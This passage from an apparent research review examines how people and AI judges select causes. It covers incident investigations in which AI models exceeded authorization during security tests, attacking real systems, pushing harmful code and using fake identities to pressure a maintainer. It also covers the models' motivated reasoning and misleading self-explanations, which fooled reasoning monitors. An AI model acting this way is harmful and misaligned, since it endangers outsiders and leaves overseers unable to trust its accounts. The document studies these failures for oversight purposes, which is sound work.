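effect of abnormality = share of "yes" for abnormal events − share of "yes" for normal events

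For people, this difference was about 25 percentage points. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had an even stronger preference for abnormal causes, while the smaller models had none. People also tended to cite violations of prescriptive norms, and GPT-4 and an early version of Claude did so to a similar degree. But text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT tended to cite violations of statistical norms.

A judge built on text-davinci-003 might therefore have exaggerated one human preference and reversed another. These models are long out of date, so their exact weights tell us little about current judges. The more lasting result is that models with similar overall agreement with people can weigh the factors quite differently. Even a model that matched the human weights might not reproduce the way the effect of abnormality reverses between conjunctive and disjunctive structures, because the weight for abnormality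 is an average over all the stories.

Newer models resemble people more than older ones do. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models the same questions as the participants in 258 psychology experiments. In the text-only experiments, the best model's average answers explained 59% of the variation in people's average answers, compared with 93% when one half of the participants' answers were used to predict the other half's. The experiments cover causal judgments and blame, but also many other subjects such as physics and emotions, so the 59% doesn't measure how closely models match people's causal selection.

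*Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* describes HCR-Reasoner, a 2025 system that deliberately adds human habits of causal judgment. A language model reads a story and records whether each possible cause was necessary, was sufficient, violated a norm or was intended. A fixed set of rules then uses these records to produce an answer. In one version of the factory story, Kate from human resources notices that nobody has oiled the machine and leaves it alone. Oiling it isn't her job, but the rules count her inaction as a cause because she chose it, which matches the human label.

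The paper reports that this method consistently brought models' answers closer to the human ones. The evidence is weaker than the number of test questions suggests. Only 133 of the 1,093 stories came directly from BIG-Bench Hard. The researchers made 30 more by changing the question, and GPT-4o wrote the other 930 by moving the existing stories to new settings. The researchers didn't collect new human answers for the rewritten stories. They assumed that the answers stayed the same and checked them with the system's own rules, which gave the same answers every time. A model that fills in the form correctly will therefore get the expected answer on those stories, even if people would answer differently.

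The form may be more useful to an overseer than the final answer because it records necessity separately from norm violation. An overseer who wants to know what produced an outcome could read only the necessity entry.

In contrast, most of the models tested in Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, did not show the human biases it examined. The researchers gave more than 20 models the same 11 problems that 48 students had answered in an earlier experiment. Each problem involved two independent causes, either of which could produce an effect. The models had to judge how likely one of these three was, given information about the others.

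People tend to make two mistakes on such problems. First, when the effect has occurred and one cause is known to be present, they don't sufficiently lower their estimate of how likely the other cause is. The other cause becomes less likely because there is less left for it to explain, but the students lowered their estimates by only about 10 percentage points. Second, people treat independent causes as if the presence of one made the other more likely. Most models lowered their estimates much more than the students did and treated the causes as independent.

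The study shows that training on human text need not pass on every human bias. It doesn't show that models are free from causal-selection bias, because the problems are about probability and nobody had to choose "the" cause. When models reasoned step by step, their answers still correlated with people's at up to about 0.85, so a high correlation can hide important differences in how people and models reason.

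Dettki and colleagues also found that most models treated the stated causes as nearly enough to produce the effect, whereas people allowed more for unmentioned causes. A model judge with this tendency might accept an explanation as complete because it names one real cause, such as the ambiguous instruction in the invented database case.

### Tests of model judges

Mittal and Arike tested whether judges notice faulty and missing steps in reasoning. They started with 450 math solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. For one test, a model rewrote a single step so that it no longer followed from the one before. Three judges then saw either the steps up to that point or the whole solution. Mittal and Arike also showed the judges the original versions to measure their false alarm rate.

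| Judge | Faulty step flagged | Correct step flagged | Solution with faulty step flagged | Correct solution flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% |

The judges were fairly good at checking a single step but much worse at checking a whole solution, and they flagged errors in 40% to 55% of the correct solutions. They also had trouble locating errors. The best judge, o4-mini, identified the exact step in 68.0% of the altered solutions, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 55.8%.

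In another test, Mittal and Arike deleted steps at random and asked the judges to rate how complete the reasoning was, from 0 to 4. The average ratings stayed around 3 even with 70% of the middle steps missing. The reference ratings were also a model's opinion, since they came from GPT-4.1, which was given the full solution and the deleted steps. But a 3 still seems far too generous when that much is missing.

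Mittal and Arike's first test is for "causality", by which they mean that a step follows logically from earlier ones. Their results concern how reliable judges are but don't show which causes judges tend to select. The deletions are the most relevant to causal selection, because a judge that overlooks missing steps may also overlook missing causes. To establish that link, researchers would have to compare how well judges detect deletions of ordinary and unusual steps of equal importance.

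To study a different weakness, Tapwal and colleagues asked model judges to compare two summaries of a document, one by a language model and one by an older method that copies sentences from the text. The summaries stayed the same, but some judges saw no labels, and others saw correct labels, swapped labels or an impressive-looking but meaningless badge. Both the verdicts and the reasons the judges gave shifted substantially with the labels. A judge can therefore cite a summary's qualities to justify a verdict that a label influenced.

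The proposed remedy makes the judge write notes on each summary, with quotations from the source document, before it states any preference. The judge can't change the notes afterwards and has to base its scores on them. This made judges much less sensitive to labels.

The labels had nothing to do with norms or control, so this study is also about reliability. But researchers could use its method to test causal selection by replacing the labels with information about how common the named cause is.

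Sometimes the scoring procedure is at fault instead of the judge. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined scores for descriptions of features inside models. In one common test, a language model reads a description and several short texts with some words or parts of words marked, then decides whether the marked parts fit the description. The software that prepared the texts put more marks on those where the feature was inactive (an average of 3.6, compared with 1.9 where it was active). A rule that only counted marks, without using the description, was right 96.9% of the time (averaged over active and inactive texts), compared with 83.8% for the language models.

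Chen gave the rule an advantage by including the number of marks in the inactive texts. A version without this number still beat the language models on 500 new features from GPT-2, by 90.2% to 84.4%. Chen did not find that the language models were counting marks, and removing the clue hardly changed the score of the one model tested without it. Published rankings of descriptions may therefore be correct, but a high score on this test is poor evidence that a description is good.

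Chen's remedy for this problem would be useful for studying human causal selection, although the problem itself is unrelated. Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best score that a rule can get without reading the explanation. For causal judgments, the equivalent rule would always accept the explanation that names the more abnormal cause. If that rule matches human raters as well as a model judge does, the judge's agreement with people is no evidence that it can recognize a faithful explanation.

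### What agreement with people can show

A judge and human raters agree more often when both are accurate, but also when both have the same bias. Suppose half of a set of explanations are faithful, and half of the faithful ones and half of the unfaithful ones name an abnormal cause. Some raters accept the faithful explanations, and others accept those that name abnormal causes. Each rater follows their own standard 90% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the others.

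| What people accept | What the judge accepts | Agreement | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful explanations | Faithful explanations | 82% | 90% |
| Abnormal causes | Abnormal causes | 82% | 50% |
| Abnormal causes | Faithful explanations | 50% | 90% |

The first two judges agree with people equally often, although one is usually right and the other is no more accurate than chance. Correcting for chance agreement would not distinguish them, because the correction is the same for both. The last judge is as accurate as the first but looks useless when researchers compare it with biased raters. A developer who chose between the last two judges by agreement with people would pick the less accurate one.

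Real raters are unlikely to be this extreme, and abnormal causes are often the influential ones, so the two standards will usually agree. Agreement with people is therefore some evidence of accuracy, particularly if the judge also agrees with the results of interventions. Cases where abnormality and influence favor different explanations are the most informative. If a judge agrees with people rather than with the intervention results in these cases, it probably shares their bias.

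None of the tests of judges described here varies how normal or controllable the named cause is. A test that did would be much cheaper with models than with human overseers, because a model can judge thousands of matched explanations without recruiting participants. Wu and colleagues found that a model's repeated answers to the same question varied very little, so running one judge many times would not replace a varied group of people. Researchers would need many different incidents and several models.

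## What incident investigations name as causes

People who investigate a real incident have to choose among its causes without a story written by a psychologist. In the summer of 2026, two organizations disclosed that AI models under security testing had acted against real people and organizations. Both published explanations quickly, then spent months rerunning parts of the events with the facts changed. Their later explanations differ from the early ones mainly in how much they attribute to the models themselves.

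### A network error and a mistaken belief

On July 30, the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Claude Mythos 5, had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The models had been doing exercises that involved breaking into a fictional company's machines to retrieve hidden data. They had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with a testing partner.

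The July account also described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The main evidence for this belief was the models' reasoning text, in which they regularly called the internet a simulation.

This explanation combines an abnormal cause with an excuse. The open connection went against the test's design, and people could have prevented it. The mistaken belief makes the models' conduct look like an honest error, and participants in the psychology experiments did not see someone as more of a cause when that person broke a rule unknowingly. If investigators judge AI systems similarly, they are likely to focus on the network when a model seems not to have known what it was doing.

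Anthropic withdrew part of this account on September 9. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. The first analysis was limited because Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The new assessment names two faults in the models, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on) and recklessness (continuing to pursue a task even when this could cause harm).

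The clearest evidence of biased reasoning comes from the Mythos 5 incident, in which the model published harmful code that outside systems then installed. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the run's results one at a time, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly treated new evidence as a sign that it was on the real internet only three times, in about 1% of its actions.

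Anthropic also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers soon after committing to its plan, but almost never by the time it published the code. It also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read (27% of the time, compared with 13%). The explanation an overseer got from the model would therefore have depended on when and how they asked.

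Experienced overseers accepted Mythos 5's July explanation of its own behavior, at least provisionally, but it did not hold up well once they tested it. This does not prove that the model knew the truth and hid it. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, and Anthropic's attempts to read its internal state gave only weak evidence of a mismatch.

It also covered three incidents that had different causes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because it shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic replayed parts of that run with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An unreleased research model wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the whole internet, then stopped as soon as it realized its mistake. It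 may have stopped only by luck, because it kept attacking in most of the replays.

Automated overseers can also accept a model's bad explanation of its own behavior. Anthropic's new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. They caught the other incidents, and separate monitors designed to block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behavior.

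### The factors in the institute's August report

The second case began at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, the institute ran a security exercise 122 times across seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. The institute counted 19 such acts, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

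In this case, the institute had deliberately allowed the internet connection, as was standard in its security testing, and had switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. Its report gives several reasons for what happened, and Out-Law, a legal news service, says the accompanying technical report lists the disabled safeguards among five possible factors. The table sorts these factors by the features that affect causal selection. The report doesn't sort them this way, so some entries are debatable.

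| Factor | Unusual? | Against a rule or standard? | Could the institute have changed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent kept looking for a way to finish the task | Persistence is common, but not to this extent | Yes, once it targeted outsiders | Only indirectly |
| The task was very hard | No | No | Yes |
| Some prompts wrongly ruled out the intended solution | Yes | Yes, a standard of proper functioning | Yes |
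| Internet access was open | Not for its security tests | No | Yes |
| The developers' filters were off | No | No | Yes |
| Nobody had built monitoring to watch the test as it ran | Apparently not | Not at the time | Yes |
| No instruction limited internet use or forbade deceiving people | No | No | Yes |

Only the faulty prompts are clearly abnormal and easy to fix. Most of the other factors were ordinary practice, so the list doesn't fit a simple preference for abnormal causes. It fits a preference for controllable causes much better, although the experimental evidence for that preference is weaker. The organization may also have listed these factors because it was writing about its own test and knew most about the parts it had set up.

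The list also puts the agent's persistence first, so the institute did not blame only the test. AISI adds that faulty prompts can't fully explain the behavior, since some agents acted this way even with the correct instructions. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route in 7 of the 10 runs where it had the faulty prompts. That rate doesn't show how much the prompts contributed to the attacks on outsiders.

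The selection is easier to see in the institute's lessons, which were to control internet access more tightly, monitor tests in real time and reconsider how it designs them. All three concern the test, which is unsurprising because the institute cannot retrain Anthropic's model.

Whether open internet access looks like a cause depends on the comparison. All 122 runs had it, so it can't explain why only some went wrong. The choice of model explains more. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) went wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol had one such run in 35, and the other five models had none in 44. These runs were not a controlled comparison, because the models may not have had equal shares of the faulty prompts. Someone who compares the exercise with the institute's other evaluations, which all already had finer network controls,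 will notice the open access instead.

Both factors were necessary. No agent could have reached an outsider without internet access, but most agents that had access left outsiders alone. An investigator can correctly name either factor as a cause, as with the permission and the instruction in the invented database case.

### Replays with the facts changed

Both organizations later tested the model's part in these events. Anthropic took the record of the Mythos 5 incident, edited the evidence at a chosen step, and let the model continue from there. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the institute did something similar for the July test. As they explain in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), an agent on a long task periodically replaces its record with a summary of its work so far. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the harmful code and proceeded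 in four steps:

1. Replace misleading words in the summary, such as "personas" for the people involved.
2. Add up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.
3. Let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another system inventing the results of its actions so that nothing reached the real internet.
4. Separately, ask the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the exercise allowed it.

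The table gives the main results for Mythos 5 from both sets of replays.

| Investigator | Change | What Mythos 5 stated | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Added signs that the internet was real | Said it might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11% | Acted outside the test in about 45%, much as before |
| Anthropic | Added one line stating outright that the target was on the public internet | – | Never used its original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% |
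| Anthropic | Reminded it which systems it could touch, right before its next step | – | Stopped in 90%, compared with 0% without a reminder |
| Anthropic | Gave the same reminder three turns earlier | – | Stopped in 40% |
| Järviniemi and colleagues | Added all 16 clarifications | Usually said that an attack would harm a real person | Continued the attack in 25 of 25 |
| Järviniemi and colleagues | Added a section telling it not to attack as well | – | Continued the attack in 3 of 25 |

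The institute's replays weaken the explanation that Mythos 5 attacked real targets because it thought they were simulated. If that belief had caused the attacks, evidence that changed what it said about its targets should also have changed what it did to them. About four clarifications were enough for Mythos 5 to say, more often than not, that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but it attacked as often with 16 clarifications as with none.

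The belief may still have made some difference, because a single blunt statement stopped the original plan in Anthropic's replays. The reason that statement worked when the 16 clarifications did not isn't obvious. The two replays concern different incidents, but timing could also have contributed. Anthropic inserted its statement into the latest result the model had seen, before the model had committed to its plan. The institute scattered its clarifications through a long summary, when the model had already created an account and begun to deceive the maintainer.

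Anthropic's results with scope reminders support this interpretation, since the same wording lost more than half its effect after three turns of the model's own activity, which the company calls a "momentum effect". XenoSpectrum likewise reports from the October analyses that recognizing the harm early reduced attacks, but that the models almost never stopped once they had begun. Momentum is easy to overlook as a cause because it is present in any long run and no single step stands out as its start.

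The replays strengthen another of the institute's August explanations, that nobody had told the agent what to avoid. An explicit instruction cut the attacks from 25 in 25 to 3 in 25. With so few replays, the true rate under the instruction could be from about 3% to 31%, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance. However, the 16 clarifications had already stated that the maintainer was not an authorized target, so Mythos 5 did not simply lack information about the limits of its task. It seems to have responded to an order but ignored a description of the same limit.

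The fault also appeared in other tests. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 invented, simulated scenarios of the same general kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because the model usually stated, correctly, that its results were fabricated. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to register an account. The newer Claude models mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or outside the task.

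None of the replays described here made the task easier or blocked internet access, so they can't show whether the model's faults or the test's faults mattered more. The replays are also simulations that start partway through an attack, and a model continuing an attack from a summary of its own plans may behave differently from one still deciding whether to start. Other models graded most of the results.

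### Reasons that sound like evidence

The institute's investigation also shows that a model's explanation of its own behavior can be plausible but unsound. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often argued at length that the person was part of the exercise. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's responses, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Another, in 83%, was that the maintainer's profile mentioned AI coding tools. These arguments are invalid because human developers commonly have such files and profiles too.

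In one answer, Mythos 5 claimed that real developers rarely advertise such tools, although doing so is common. An overseer who knows how programmers work today would probably reject the argument, but one who doesn't might find it convincing, just as someone who misjudges how often agents have write permission would prefer the wrong explanation of the database case. This is an inference, because nobody tested how human readers responded to these answers.

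Some of the other arguments were circular. For instance, Mythos 5 reasoned that a responsible exercise would never require an attack on a stranger, so the person it was attacking could not be a stranger. This assumes that the exercise required the attack. All the invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If carelessness alone had produced them, some should have supported the opposite conclusion.

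The researchers take this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", probably aimed at completing the task. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish, but they had no access to information about the training and describe their evidence as indirect. They could not vary this suspected cause in their replays.

### Why newer models behaved better

Newer Claude models did much better in both organizations' tests. In the institute's 100 scenarios, Opus 5 tried to deliver harmful code in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. The rates were higher in Anthropic's September replication, where Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in 30%. The rates evidently depend heavily on the scenario.

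According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic's October assessment suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while the institute cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognized a test. These positions are compatible and differ mainly in emphasis. Järviniemi and colleagues do not deny that training helped, but they say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to it.

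Anthropic has some experimental evidence for its view. Adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a test kept out of training. Because this experiment changed the proposed cause directly, it is stronger evidence than a comparison of old and new models. But it measured biased reasoning, not attacks on outsiders. Anthropic also searched its training data for the source of the problem and found no single root cause.

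The institute found that Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs, far less often than the newer Claude models. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 identified it at least partly as an alignment test 45% of the time, again much less often than the newer models. Awareness of being tested could have made the newer models behave well, but the same training could also have made them both more careful and more alert to tests. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary how much a scenario looks like a test while keeping the model the same.

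### Four readings of the early accounts

The July and August accounts gave more space to networks, settings and instructions than the later ones did. Causal selection is one possible reason. Anthropic's July explanation fits what the psychology predicts, since it named an abnormal connection that somebody could have prevented. The institute's list fits less well, because most of its controllable factors were normal. Investigators might also differ from the participants in the bank-story study, who readily rated an AI as a major cause when it had chosen the crime.

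Another reading is that the investigators named the right things to fix first. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. An organization can disconnect a network in minutes, but finding and correcting a fault in a model's training may take months. AISI acted on its list before it published anything detailed about the model. By October 1, it had tightened internet controls, introduced live monitoring, changed how it designs tests, and resumed most of the evaluations (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Three weeks later, AISI (2026) described the August report as a "first step" and the model's alignment as "an additional dimension" of what had happened.

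This illustrates the functional argument for causal selection and the limitation that the formal models predict. Isolating the network protects outsiders during tests, but not when a model has internet access for ordinary work. In that case, protecting them requires examining the model's disposition, which both organizations eventually did.

How easy each cause was to check may also have mattered. An engineer can confirm an open connection from the configuration files, but needs hundreds of replays to learn whether a stated belief influenced a model's actions. Investigators could therefore cite settings more often in early accounts, even if they had no preference for abnormal or controllable causes.

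A developer also has a commercial reason to prefer faults in a test to faults in its product. When the institute first disclosed its incident, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted Anthropic as saying that the incident showed the need to discuss "how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents", which emphasizes evaluation. Yet in its September assessment, Anthropic criticized its own model in detail and published the full record of the Mythos 5 run. Both organizations also arranged for METR, an independent evaluation group, to review the evidence.

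The institute had the opposite incentive, to blame the model rather than its own settings, but it was frank about the settings in its August report. That counts against self-protection as the explanation, unless the institute thought it would look better by admitting to faults it was already fixing. Out-Law mentions a further suspicion, that the incidents were a publicity stunt to show how powerful the models are. A developer with that motive would want to emphasize what its model did. People can find an institutional interest to fit almost any account, so such interests explain little unless someone specifies in advance which explanation each should produce.

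Case reports cannot show which of these readings is right. In Anthropic's incidents, the open connection was abnormal, controllable, quick to fix, easy to verify and less embarrassing for the developer than a reckless model, so every reading predicts that the first account would mention it. The institute's case helps slightly because its open connection was standard practice and the report still named it, which suggests that rarity was not the main reason. But a bias toward controllable causes and a sensible order of repairs would each have produced the same list.

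## Trials of other ways to collect and score explanations

Incident investigators can spend months rerunning one event, but people who build datasets and explanation tools need a procedure they can repeat thousands of times. Researchers disagree about what that procedure should aim for. Miller wants AI systems to choose causes much as people do, including by favoring abnormal ones, and argues that showing someone a causal chain does not by itself explain anything. If the goal is trust, Miller says designers should weigh simplicity, generality and fit with the listener's existing beliefs "beside or even above likelihood".

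Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) object in *QUACKIE* that human labels reflect what people think a model should do, so a method can score well by giving convincing explanations that don't match the model's reasoning.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Miller is mainly concerned with how to talk to people and Rychener and colleagues with how to build an answer key. A system could record every cause it can verify and then choose which ones to mention. The positions do conflict when a single human judgment is used to decide both what to mention and what counts as correct, as when the cause that annotators prefer becomes the answer key.

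### Letting people choose what an explanation shows

The best evidence for selection comes from *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with help from a model trained on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes. The screen showed the model's prediction and highlighted the ten words that seemed to have influenced it most. In the selective versions, people had first marked the words they considered relevant in ten sample reviews. Software used their choices to predict which highlighted words they would find irrelevant, and grayed those out. Each participant then judged 20 new reviews, half of which the model had got wrong.

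In an experiment with 118 people, one group saw all the model's highlights, one had written down relevant words, and one had agreed or disagreed with the model's highlights. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in over-reliance, which is how often people accepted the model's wrong answers. The group that wrote down words tended to do worst. Its members listed only about 11 different words each, while people who judged the model's highlights approved about 52, and the software often grayed out useful words such as "best".

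A follow-up with 161 people used the majority view of a panel instead of each person's own choices. When participants saw randomly chosen reviews, selective explanations raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8% and cut over-reliance from 44.4% to 31.5%. When they saw the same 20 reviews as in the earlier experiment, there was no improvement. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the set of reviews, because people's mistakes were concentrated on two of them. They may be right, but the evidence for a benefit comes from one comparison of about 80 people.

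The figures imply that people accepted the model's correct answers about equally often with either kind of explanation (94% and 95%), so nearly all of the gain came from rejecting wrong ones. This may be because, when the model was wrong, graying out words raised the share of highlights that supported the right answer from 35.9% to 43.5%. In one review, the software grayed out words such as "this" and "to", which had counted towards the model's wrong answer. Graying them out helps someone judge the review, but an overseer who wants to know why the model failed needs to see them. People who saw selective explanations generally felt that they understood the model better, but the experiments did not test whether they did.

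These results also provide little evidence about the preference for abnormal causes that Miller describes. The published version of *Selective Explanations* lists relevance, abnormality and changeability as possible goals, but the experiments tested only relevance. In some uses, relevance is the reverse of abnormality, because it favors reasons that match a person's own over reasons that would surprise them. For engineers looking for faults, the paper suggests asking which features the model should not base its decisions on. That would probably suit overseers better, but it is untested. The paper also acknowledges that selection can conflict with faithfulness. When faithfulness is critical, it suggests keeping the full explanation and adding highlights.

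Miller's survey includes some evidence against leaving causes out. Kulesza and colleagues gave people explanations of song recommendations that varied in how correct and how complete they were. Explanations that were both correct and complete gave people the most accurate understanding of the system, although they took more effort to use. The explanations people liked least were correct but incomplete, as is an explanation that names only one of two true causes.

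### Tasks with a known cause

Rychener and colleagues scored explanations without asking annotators which ones were correct, by choosing a task whose definition determines the correct explanation. A model predicts whether a passage contains the answer to a question. When it correctly predicts that the passage does, the correct explanation is the sentence with the answer, since the question is unanswerable without it. On Wikipedia passages, a method that measures how sensitive the model is to each word found this sentence 91% of the time for one of the two models tested, compared with 25% for random guessing.

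The researchers also tested whether the models relied on the key sentence, measuring confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping only that sentence usually made little difference to a model's confidence, while deleting it lowered confidence by an average of 0.54 to 0.73. One model's confidence was almost always 0 or 1, so its average drop of 0.54 to 0.68 means that it still reported an answer in roughly a third to nearly half of the passages after the key sentence was deleted. It may have found a second mention of the answer or relied on some other clue. The key therefore partly describes what a model ought to use, which is the fault that Rychener and colleagues find in human labels.

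Newer projects change something and observe the result, so their answer keys depend more on what models do:

- *Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses tasks in which a fixed rule turns intermediate work into a decision, such as adding up the scores on a grading rubric. Researchers can edit a score and know exactly how the decision should change if the model really uses the rubric.
- *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) inserts a word or phrase. Suppose a model's judgment of Jordan changes when "Jordan stayed late at the office" becomes "Jordan secretly stayed late at the office". A faithful self-explanation should then mention the secrecy.
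- *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays the beginning of a successful agent run exactly and then injects an error. This produced 12,326 failed runs with known causes, without experts having to decide which agent was "directly responsible", as they did for Zhang and colleagues.
- *AgenTracer* also injects faults, and labels other failed runs by replaying them with changes. As Pakhomov and Nijkamp report, one criticism is that it regenerates the whole run, so the steps before the injected error may change too.

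Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for a check that needs no planted cause, in which researchers compare what a model says about its own behavior with what it does on related inputs. If an agent says it would have asked for confirmation had the instruction mentioned live data, researchers can add that detail and see whether it asks. This resembles the prediction-based scoring described earlier, except that the model itself makes the prediction.

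A model's self-explanation can still pass these tests if the model makes a sensible guess that happens to be right. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) therefore examines the model's internals to see whether a cause that researchers have manipulated enters the computation that produces the explanation.

### Why planted causes may be too easy

Causes that researchers plant may differ from those that arise naturally. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained small language models to have harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They made 61 models using seven training methods and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method. They then tried to identify the quirks from the models' internal activity.

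The tools' success depended heavily on the training method. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers worked them into the model's ordinary training data, which is closer to how a natural quirk might arise. They were also harder to find in new models trained to imitate the quirky ones, where one tool's accuracy fell from 41.1% to 16.3%. A method that does well on easily planted causes may therefore do much worse on natural ones. But the study tested tools for reading a model's internals, so it does not show how much harder written explanations would be to judge when the causes are natural.

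*How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a model with a planted behavior should remain as capable as the original. Its review of earlier work shows that researchers usually measured how often the behavior appeared but rarely checked whether the model's reasoning text or internal activity still looked natural.

Planted causes also tend to be abnormal, which is a problem for studying causal selection. An injected error is usually the one wrong step in a run that was going well, and "secretly" stands out in a sentence about working late. A judge that always chose the most abnormal factor would probably score well on both tests. Keys based on injected errors may also omit ordinary factors that were necessary for the failure, such as a permission the agent had all along. These are inferences from how researchers built the tests, and planting some common, permitted causes would help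 check them.

### Three questions about the deleted database

A better labeling procedure would use people's judgment without letting it determine which causes are real. For the invented database case, labelers could receive a stated contrast and then answer three separate questions. No study described here has tested the full procedure, but researchers have tried some of its parts.

The question "Why did the agent delete the database?" leaves out the contrast, which is what should have happened instead. Miller suggests that a system could compare the event with the normal case, but that default leads to the abnormal cause. It is clearer to ask why this run ended in a deletion and yesterday's did not. If the agent had write permission in both runs but only this run's instruction was ambiguous, the answer is the ambiguous instruction. If the question instead compares the agent with another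 that received the same instruction but had no write permission, the answer is the permission.

Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, tested this idea on 100 short biographies, with three annotators for each. Some annotators marked words that explained why a person was described as, for example, a surgeon, and others marked words that explained why the person was a surgeon rather than a physician. The contrast reduced the average number of marked words from eight to four. In one biography, annotators given the contrast did not mark "medical degree", which a physician would also have. But annotators given different questions agreed about as much as those given the same question, so the contrast led people to mark fewer words without much changing which ones they considered relevant. The annotators were explaining labels, not a model's behavior, so the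 effect on explanations of an agent's actions is still unknown.

**Which factors would have changed the outcome if removed?** Annotators can suggest candidates, but reruns should settle the answer. Researchers have already tested this step with AI agents. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, for instance, change individual steps in failed runs to find out which ones caused the failure. Several precautions matter:

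- The agent in the reruns should be the one that failed, because, as *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) warns, a repair that works for another agent may not work for this one.
- Each version needs many reruns, because the agent's behavior varies.
- The rerun should start before the factor had any effect. If the agent has already changed files because of an ambiguous instruction, correcting only the instruction leaves it in a situation that would never normally occur.

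When either factor alone was enough, researchers also have to remove the other one first. No one has tested whether people judging AI explanations would be less biased if they had to answer this question instead of naming "the cause", but the psychology experiments on question wording give some reason to expect it.

**How much did each factor matter?** Suppose that researchers rerun the agent 100 times under each of four conditions and get these invented results:

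| | Write permission | No write permission |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction | 90 deletions | 0 deletions |
| Clear instruction | 5 deletions | 0 deletions |

Clarifying the instruction prevents 85 deletions, and removing the permission prevents 90. These numbers add up to more than the 90 deletions there are to explain, because most deletions need both factors. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the total by averaging the effect of adding each factor before and after the other:

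instruction = (0 + 85) / 2 = 42.5

permission = (5 + 90) / 2 = 47.5

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) estimates the importance of an agent's steps in this way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that its validation used only two synthetic causal models, so the evidence for it is limited.

Psychologists have tested a simpler measure that doesn't require reruns. In Chockler and Halpern's formula, as Miller describes it, a factor's responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of other changes needed before removing the factor would prevent the outcome. If there are two factors and both were necessary, N is 0 and each gets a score of 1. If either alone was enough, each gets 1/2. Unlike the formulas for causal selection, this one doesn't account for how normal the factors are. Gerstenberg and Lagnado found that it predicted how people assigned responsibility in a team game, but they didn't test it on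 explanations of AI.

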